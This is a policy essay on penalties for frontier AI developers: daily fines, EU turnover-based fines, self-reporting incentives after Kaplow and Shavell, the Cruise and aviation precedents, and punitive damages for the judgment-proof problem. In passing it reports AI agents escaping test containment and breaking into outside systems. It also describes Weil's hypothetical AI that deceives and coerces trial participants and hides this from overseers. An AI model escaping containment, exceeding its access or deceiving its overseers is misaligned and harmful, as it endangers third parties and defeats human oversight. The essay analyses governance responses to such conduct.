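California's law doesn't specify how to count violations. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving promised risk ratings out of the documents for three releases. If each release is one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. If a court counted each of the four dangers in OpenAI's framework separately, the maximum would be $12 million.

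### Fines that grow every day

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a daily fine of the same size among an earlier federal draft's changes to the approach of California, New York and Illinois.

A daily fine suits late reports. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after logging it. The FRONTIER Act would give a company 72 hours to report a loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was injured. If that rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been 26 days late, and the company could have been fined $26 million. California's maximum fine for one late report is $1 million, however late it is.

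It is less clear how a daily fine would apply to a skipped test. A prosecutor could argue that the violation continued until the company ran the test, while the company could argue that it ended on the day of release. The resulting fines could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Some of the bill's other penalties are weak. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets a fine of only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a large developer that builds or runs a frontier model without registering. The bill also forbids verification organisations from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but it sets no fine for doing so.

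The bill's rule against knowingly inaccurate statements covers only the reports that developers publish about each model. A company that lied in a confidential incident report could still be prosecuted, because federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency.

State attorneys general could sue for the daily fines if they had signed up to receive the reports. This matters if a president is friendly with a developer and the Justice Department does nothing. But once the federal attorney general sued over a violation, states could not sue over the same one. By suing for very little, the federal attorney general could therefore stop a state from seeking more.

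Several other bills also use daily fines:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers take part in a federal testing programme. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would owe at least $1 million a day.
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* puts the fine for failing to comply at no less than $100,000 a day while the model remains available.
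- Warner and Senator Brian Schatz have also proposed a permanent AI Safety Board. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that their bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.
- New York legislators want to replace the RAISE Act's fixed amounts with daily ones. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

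The first two bills set a minimum fine, while most of the others set a maximum. A minimum fine is harder for executives to treat as a cost of doing business, and a sympathetic judge cannot reduce it to a token amount.

Warner's access bill has a loophole, though. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* notes that the attorney general would have to give a company notice and seven days to comply before starting enforcement. A developer in a hurry might release its model, wait for the notice, and then give the agency access without paying anything.

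RAISE Act 2.0 would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. This would extend the law to a laboratory that spends heavily on AGI but sells nothing.

### Prison and other criminal penalties

The FRONTIER Act would reserve criminal punishment for people who wilfully defied an emergency order. They could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The clause also covers anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, so an executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running would be committing a crime.

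But the crime could occur only after officials had found the danger and issued an order. A manager who ignored warnings like those at OpenAI in May and June 2026, when no order existed, would face no criminal penalty under this clause.

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish people earlier in the process and more harshly. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which MeriTalk compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The maximum would apply only in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Those who could be punished include certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected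 with a violation.

Recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A prosecutor therefore wouldn't have to prove that an executive intended to break the law, which makes the threat of prosecution more credible.

RAISE Act 2.0 takes a milder approach to personal responsibility by requiring a senior officer to certify the company's filings. The signature would make it harder to claim later that nobody in charge knew what the filings contained.

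Australia's planned penalties are the least settled. Mayger reports that the government accepted a review's recommendation to allow criminal punishment for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". It also accepted a proposed "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to developers that fail to take reasonable precautions against harm caused by their models. Ministers haven't yet said how large the penalties would be.

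The new offence would address a difficulty with hacking laws, which generally punish people who intend to enter a computer without permission. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agent to enter the Medicare portal. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since September 2024. If an employee bribes a foreign official for a company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a director knew about the payment.

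If this were applied to AI, a court could ask whether the developer had isolated the agent properly and watched what it did. The offence would depend on harm as well as carelessness, unlike the American and European penalties. Parliament would still have to decide whether a break-in that exposed little of value counted as harm.

The bribery offence also usefully allows a maximum fine of three times the benefit the company gained, so a company that profits more from the crime can owe more. No frontier AI law sets fines this way yet.

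### The fines in minutes of revenue

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. The company hasn't confirmed the figure. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes.

| Law or proposal | Largest penalty, unless marked as a minimum | What it punishes | Size for a company earning $70 billion a year |
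|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Breach or false statement | 7.5 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Breach or false statement | 7.5 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (in force) | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach, misleading information or defying an order | 11 days, if turnover was also $70 billion in the year used |
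| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | Breach or false statement | 0.5% of revenue while it lasts |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (proposed) | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison if wilful | Defying an order | 5% of revenue while it lasts |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day for later violations | Breach | 0.5%, then 1.6% of revenue while it lasts |
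| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | At least $1 million a day | Breach | At least 0.5% of revenue while it lasts |
| Warner's access bill (proposed) | At least $100,000 a day | Breach | At least 0.05% of revenue while it lasts |
| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed) | Reportedly $250,000 per violation per day | Breach | 0.1% of revenue while it lasts |
| Sanders–Casar bill (proposed) | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Breach of the ban or pause | Could end the company |
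| Australia (planned) | No amounts yet | Serious breach, or harm after a lack of reasonable care | Unknown |

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which would be about half of one percent of OpenAI's revenue if Axios' sources were right. The fine would still be small relative to revenue if OpenAI earned $40 billion a year, as other reports suggested in August. OpenAI would then take 13 minutes to earn $1 million, instead of seven and a half.

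The largest developers spend so much on computing that they have much less money to spare than their revenue suggests, so revenue isn't the only sensible comparison for a fine. The fine also has to be compared with what the company gains from the breach. With a 20% chance of punishment, a $1 million fine costs the company $200,000 on average, which could be enough to make it file a report that takes an employee a few days to write.

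At $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's fine would take almost seven years to reach the $2.5 billion needed to stop the developer in the earlier example from skipping a test to release its model sooner.

The fines also affect companies differently depending on their size. For a developer just above California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue. The companies training the most capable models are likely to be among those least affected.

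### Why a share of last year's turnover falls behind

A fine based on turnover (total sales) avoids part of this problem because it rises as the company grows. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The fines of up to 7% mentioned in news reports come from a different part of the act and apply to banned uses of AI.

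Last year's turnover is a poor guide to what a fast-growing company can afford now. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. If its turnover that year was $20 billion, the largest possible fine in 2026, at 3%, would be $600 million. At the reported current rate of $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in that much in about three days, and the fine would be less than 0.9% of its annualised revenue. The real maximum would be lower still, because a growing company sells less over a whole year than its latest annualised rate suggests.

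If a company's current revenue is g times its revenue in the year used to calculate the fine, a 3% maximum becomes 3%/g of current revenue. If revenue has tripled since that year, the maximum is 1% of current revenue.

The lag may not get worse during a long investigation. In competition cases, the Commission bases the maximum fine on turnover in the financial year before its decision, not the year before the offence. If it does the same here, the maximum for a decision in 2028 would depend on turnover in 2027. A growing developer that fought the case for two years would then face a higher maximum, which would offset some of the benefit of paying later.

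Turnover also has little to do with how dangerous a company is. Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025. If the Commission counted all of it, Google could owe about $12 billion for the same breach that would cost OpenAI $600 million, and much of the difference would come from search advertising. A laboratory that sold nothing would face at most €15 million, even if it had spent billions of euros on its model.

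These are only maximums. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Europe's first investigations

The Commission was in touch with OpenAI and Anthropic before it had the power to fine them. Two days before that power took effect, officials said both companies had told them about the summer's break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were considering whether to follow up more formally.

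On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. These requests come before formal proceedings, but a company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can do its own evaluation of the model.

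Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds from the same report that the companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that the office had begun enforcing the rules but didn't name the companies.

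### Does the European law cover a model under test?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act does not cover the break-ins, because the models were being tested when they escaped.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave a different interpretation. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

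This answer is appealing for victims, but it fits poorly with duties that a company is supposed to meet in advance. Suppose two developers test equally dangerous models in equally weak containment, and only one model escapes. On the official's reading, the act would cover only the developer whose model escaped. That developer would learn after the accident that it should have assessed and reduced the risk beforehand, while the other could carry on as before. The act would then penalize bad luck instead of requiring precautions in advance.

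The Commission has a stronger argument about models that were already available to customers when tested, because the exclusion covers only work done before release. Legislators could settle the question for models not yet released by applying the containment rules to any test of a sufficiently capable model.

Timing may be an even bigger obstacle to a fine. The break-ins took place between April and July, but Article 101 didn't apply until 2 August. European law forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when an offence was committed, so both companies could argue that the Commission can't fine them for what happened in July. It could still fine them for failures that continued into August, such as inadequate safeguards, or for misleading answers to its questions.

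A fine may not be the Commission's first choice. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects orders to correct problems to outnumber major fines in the first year.

The AI Office has also opened a channel through which engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox. This could raise the chance of punishment at lower cost than hiring more inspectors, especially for breaches that have no outside victim. The office's general complaints form doesn't cover the duties of model developers, but companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer through a separate channel.

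### Federal and state enforcement in the United States

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The FTC has no law specific to frontier safety, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that it isolated its test agents when it knew it didn't, the agency might call this deceptive. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It first obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and can then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of the order. Each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation. The first case against a developer might therefore cost it little, but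 would make later misconduct more expensive.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face attack could become the first real test of SB 53. He would have to overcome the state emergency office's view that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. The Midas Project's allegation may be easier to prove, because a developer that breaks its own safety framework violates the law even if nobody reports an incident.

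If Bonta proved all three alleged breaches and a court counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would equal about 23 minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. The lawsuit could matter more than the fine because it could force OpenAI to produce internal records showing whether it did the loss-of-control assessments, and because every developer would learn from a ruling how closely it has to follow its own framework.

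## Punishing failures without driving them into hiding

California can investigate OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack partly because OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email that OpenAI sent late, and might never have known without it. Fining OpenAI for that breach would in practice have punished it for sending the email. A developer that expects such a fine may decide to fix the problem quietly, which leaves the victims unaware and lets its rivals make the same mistake.

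If officials promised never to punish a failure that a company reports, companies would have less reason to prevent failures. The penalty for a reported failure has to be low enough that companies still come forward and high enough that they take care beforehand.

### When a company will report itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to Becker's model of punishment. A company that has broken a rule can admit it and pay a fine of r. If it stays silent, officials catch it with probability p and fine it a larger amount, s. The expected fine for staying silent is p × s, so the company will report itself if r is no more than p × s.

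Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a concealed breach, and the fine for one is $1 billion. Concealing a breach then costs the company $200 million on average, so the fine for a reported breach must be no more than $200 million. If it were $300 million, the company would do better to keep quiet.

The $800 million discount doesn't make the breach more attractive, because the company expects to lose $200 million whether it plans to confess or to hide. By the same logic, confession can't make up for weak enforcement. Deterring the $500 million breach in the earlier example would still take a fine of more than $2.5 billion for concealment, and the fine for a reported breach could then rise to about $500 million.

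When companies confess, society gains because officials don't have to hunt for them and early warning can limit the damage. Confessions save officials the most work when they know about the harm but not who caused it. Hugging Face had reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI's admission identified the source.

Kaplow and Shavell add that the discount should shrink as investigators gather evidence. If investigators had a 70% chance of identifying the culprit, a reporting fine of up to $700 million would be low enough to encourage reporting. A company that could pay $200 million today and might have to pay $700 million next month has a good reason to report quickly.

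In practice, companies often stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, that some offenders underestimate the risk or don't realise they have broken a rule, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. A single reporting fine can't suit all of them. If a victim hasn't noticed a break-in and the chance of discovery is only 1%, silence costs the company $10 million on average, and no company would pay $200 million to report it instead.

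### The other costs of confessing

A company that reports a breach may also lose customers and face lawsuits. Suppose the publicity would cost it $250 million. If its report becomes public, it is certain to lose that money. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing $1.25 billion, which is the $1 billion fine plus the $250 million. Silence therefore costs $250 million on average, the same as the publicity alone, so any fine for a reported breach would make reporting cost more than silence.

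| Situation | Chance of discovery | Fine if officials discover a concealed breach | Loss from publicity | Highest fine a company would pay to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 20% | $1 billion | None | $200 million |
| Report becomes public | 20% | $1 billion | $250 million | $0 |
| Extra $1 billion penalty for concealment | 20% | $2 billion | $250 million | $200 million |
| Better detection | 40% | $1 billion | $250 million | $250 million |

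If reports were confidential, a company would pay up to $250 million to report, because it would risk the publicity only by staying silent. But customers would learn nothing. An extra penalty for concealment avoids that problem, and American law already uses such penalties elsewhere. Kaplow and Shavell point out that failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment, apart from any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws work similarly.

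The AI laws do this less well. SB 53 doesn't fine a company just for having an incident, but a report could reveal that the company had broken its own safety framework, which could bring a fine of up to $1 million. Hiding the incident would be a second violation, with another fine of up to $1 million. At the maximum fines and a 20% chance of discovery, hiding it would cost $400,000 on average, compared with $1 million for reporting it. Looking only at the fines, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

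The daily fines in the FRONTIER Act give a company a stronger reason to report on time, but they could discourage a company that is already very late from reporting at all. Suppose a company is 100 days past the deadline, and there is a 20% chance that officials will discover the incident when it is 365 days late. Reporting now could cost $100 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of 20% of $365 million, or $73 million. A company that was only 20 days late would still save money by reporting. Congress could fix this by capping the fine for companies that come forward before anyone asks.

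### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company about 90% owned by General Motors, paid three fines after a serious accident in San Francisco, all for leaving facts out of its accounts of what happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

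Cruise staff met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. The DMV says Cruise staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

A Cruise employee also called the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) alleges that he said the car stopped immediately and didn't mention the dragging. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received the full video on 19 October. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The official who had requested the video said in a sworn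 declaration to the commission that Cruise had never offered it proactively.

Cruise was more open with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, but not in its written reports. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that staff tried to show NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but the part with the dragging didn't play because of technical difficulties. They sent a copy the same day. Cruise's written report that afternoon omitted the dragging, although the form asked for "post-crash details". A second report on 11 October omitted it too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, 32 days after the accident.

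| Date | Authority | Sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits, with no end date | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting | Two incomplete crash reports |
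| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution | A false record in a federal investigation |

Cruise first offered the state commission $75,000. According to a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission, a judge asked why it shouldn't pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise eventually paid that amount, $112,500 in total. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum the commission could impose, although the commission's earlier order had also cited a law allowing up to $100,000 per offence.

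The three fines came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024), so the fines equalled about 0.02% of its investment.

The suspension hurt much more, and came only 22 days after the accident. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, CBS News reported, but had to stop its driverless service in California. The company then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. Its permit to carry passengers was still suspended when the state commission fined the company the following June, NBC Bay Area reported.

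In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxis (*GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles*, 2024). The company cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and didn't mention the accident. Losing its permits can't have helped Cruise compete, but General Motors might have closed an expensive business anyway.

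It is also hard to tell how much of the suspension was punishment for concealment, because the DMV gave the cars' behaviour as a separate reason. An honest company might have lost its permits too, and a manager who expects that may risk staying silent. Silence was a bad risk for Cruise, because there was a victim and regulators could demand the video. It may be safer for an AI developer whose agent escapes from a test, because the only evidence may be on the developer's own computers.

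The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, even though it offered to cooperate only after they opened an investigation. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company that waits until it is under investigation should get a smaller discount than one that comes forward before then.

The case also suggests that reporting forms should have specific questions. NHTSA's form included a question about what happened after the crash, so investigators could easily prove that Cruise had left something out. Under SB 53, which requires only a plain description, a developer could leave out earlier warnings without clearly making a false statement.

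### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them, so NASA agreed to collect the reports. Under the system described in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic describes a problem on a form. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and removes anything in the report that could identify those involved. The FAA promises not to use the report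 to punish anyone.

The FAA may still discover a violation in another way. It can then record that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of becoming aware of it, or of when the pilot should have become aware.

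NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory fairly well. Officials will probably learn of a crash anyway, so they don't need to offer much in return for a report. They are much less likely to learn that a pilot misheard an instruction and corrected the mistake, and a pilot who reports that kind of error effectively faces no fine.

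AOPA, a pilots' association, says that pilots often file reports to get this protection. The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached the reports' confidentiality. These are signs that people trust the system, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and warning equipment have also improved, so we can't tell from the accident record how much the reports contributed.

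Reports would be hard to keep anonymous in an AI version. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a detailed account of a large escape would probably identify the company. The body receiving the reports could publish the technical weakness without describing the incident. It might also do better to collect reports from individual engineers, who, like pilots, may fear for their careers.

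AI developers also have more to gain from carelessness than pilots do. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake makes no money, while a developer that skips a safety check can release its model sooner. If the developer could avoid any penalty by reporting the breach, skipping the check would be profitable. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent would therefore matter even more for AI.

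### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour is a legal promise to reduce or waive punishment for people who meet certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, suggested that incident reporting might work better when combined with safe harbours or other incentives. SB 53 adopted incident reporting but did not reduce fines for companies that report their own failures.

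*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour under which a company could receive a lower penalty, or immunity, if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it. Certain serious or bad-faith cases wouldn't qualify. A company could use the safe harbour if an audit revealed that an engineer had misconfigured a test network, but it shouldn't be able to if executives had known about the problem and kept testing to meet a deadline.

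*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study focused on India, recommends compulsory reports of high-risk incidents and protection from liability for reporting in good faith. Legislators would need to decide whether that protection covers only government fines or also victims' claims for compensation. A government can waive its own fine to obtain a report, but if it also barred victims' claims, victims would have to bear their own losses to encourage companies to report.

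### Making silence riskier

Rewards for whistleblowers can raise the chance of discovery. Under a 2010 law, when someone's information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays that person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. SB 53 protects certain employees who speak up but doesn't pay them. Copying the SEC's formula would do little unless the fines also rose, because SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. With a $1 billion fine, even a 10% reward would be $100 million, probably far more than needed to persuade someone to come forward.

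Some evidence suggests that money encourages employees to report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% in industries where they can't. Health care may differ in other ways, and false invoices may be easier to recognise than an inadequate safety test.

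Rewards could also tempt an employee to go straight to the government, or to wait while a problem grows and the likely fine rises. The SEC partly addresses this by letting employees who report internally first keep their place in the queue for a reward if they contact the SEC within 120 days. For an AI agent that is still running, a deadline of a few days would make more sense.

Outsiders can find hidden failures too. *FLARE-AI* (2026) discusses safe harbours that protect security researchers from legal risk when they report flaws responsibly and in good faith. Without this protection, a researcher who proves that a model can break out of its restrictions may worry that the developer will sue.

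Criminologists call offences missing from official records the "dark figure" of crime. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the term to AI incidents because most of what the public knows about them comes from cases developers chose to publish. In the record it examines, data from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. If outsiders can find such traces months later, a developer considering silence has to expect a higher chance of being caught.

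### Near misses and the cost of looking

Near misses can reveal a weakness while it is still easy to fix. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of how governments manage AI risk, includes among its criteria whether reporting rules explicitly cover near misses and the precursors of major risks.

*Deviant Machines* makes a related case for counting the escape attempts that a company contains. Suppose two companies each have two escapes by their agents in a year, out of four attempts at the first company and 4,000 at the second. The first company's containment failed half the time, while the second's worked 99.95% of the time but faced agents that kept trying to get out. Counting only escapes would make the two companies look the same, even though their engineers have very different problems.

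Fining companies for near misses could make this information harder to get. Suppose two equally careless developers each have ten near misses a year. One searches its records thoroughly and finds nine, while the other barely looks and finds one. If the fine were $10 million for each near miss found, the first developer would pay $90 million and the second $10 million. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. A fine for every discovery would have made both searches more expensive.

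Even the $200 million reporting fine in the basic example gives a company no reason to look for breaches. If a breach has happened, the company expects to lose $200 million whether it finds and reports the breach or never learns of it. Suppose a search costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of uncovering a breach. The reporting fine would have to fall to $160 million for the company to break even on the search, which would then save it $40 million half the time.

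A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has the same weakness, because a company that doesn't look may never have to report. The FAA's rule is better because its ten days can also start when a pilot should have known. An AI law could require developers to search their test records regularly and punish those that don't, even if nobody can prove they missed an incident.

Near misses that a developer finds and reports promptly should usually bring no fine, unless someone deliberately broke a rule. The developer should still have to fix the weakness and tell anyone affected. If it ignores the problem and the same weakness causes another incident, it should face a large penalty, because it already knew about the weakness. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported the forbidden internet access its staff saw in late May without being fined, but would have risked a large penalty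 by letting the tests continue unchanged.

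## When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Raising a penalty has no further effect once the penalty exceeds everything a company owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because no court can collect the rest. An AGI developer could be in the same position on a much larger scale.

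### A catastrophe larger than the company

Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point. It would prevent $25 billion in expected harm, so it is worth that much to society. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard is worth only $5 billion to the developer. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the developer will leave it out, even if the developer is certain that a court would take everything it has after a catastrophe.

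| What the developer is worth | Most it can lose in the catastrophe | What the safeguard is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay for all the harm | $5 trillion | $25 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $5 million |

Damages of $50 trillion wouldn't improve the last three rows, because the developer would already have lost everything. The table also overstates how much courts could collect. Much of an AI company's value is in its share price, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe, before victims could be paid. A developer might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

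Shavell found that judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause, take too little care and take on too many dangerous projects. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it cuts the expected loss of a developer worth $1 trillion from $10 billion to $5 billion. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so the safeguard cuts its expected loss from $10 billion to zero. If the safeguard cost $8 billion, the developer would therefore buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. This works only if the developer expects courts to treat the safeguard as part of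 reasonable care. Even then, it wouldn't buy the safeguard at $20 billion.

A fine for leaving out the safeguard could make the developer better off buying it. Leaving out the $20 billion safeguard saves the developer $15 billion after the extra liability. If officials would notice the omission 80% of the time, a fine of just over $18.75 billion would outweigh that saving, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay it. But that fine is about 30 times the largest one OpenAI could face in Europe, based on its reported 2025 revenue.

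### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

A court can't collect full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, when the developer can still pay. These damages would reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

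He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

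The damages for a warning accident must be larger if the developer might never have one. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing our $5 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $25 billion, and a 10% chance of causing a smaller warning accident first. The damages for the smaller accident would have to include an extra $250 billion for the developer to expect to pay $25 billion.

Weil sets out a formula for each victim's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

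S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total harm that the developer should have expected to cause and could pay for. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the same measure averaged over all the smaller harms. Suppose certain precautions would have halved the victim's expected injury. EP is 1 if they would also have halved the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would have cut it by only 10%.

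In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP is $100,000 and CT is $10 million, so each participant would get $20 million if EP and EA are equal. But this assumes the accident was certain to happen. If it had only a 10% chance, the expected harm, CT, was $1 million, and each participant should get $200 million. Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did. That would give $20 million again, and the developer would pay, on average, for only a tenth of the risk. A jury would therefore also have to estimate how likely the accident had been.

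American law is a long way from allowing this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents probably won't meet that standard. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's compensation. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened.

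Weil replies that punitive damages are usually meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages don't deter enough, and that this purpose doesn't depend on malice. State courts could change their own rules, but he thinks legislation is more likely. If a law were passed in advance, developers would also know what they might owe, which could help with the constitutional objection.

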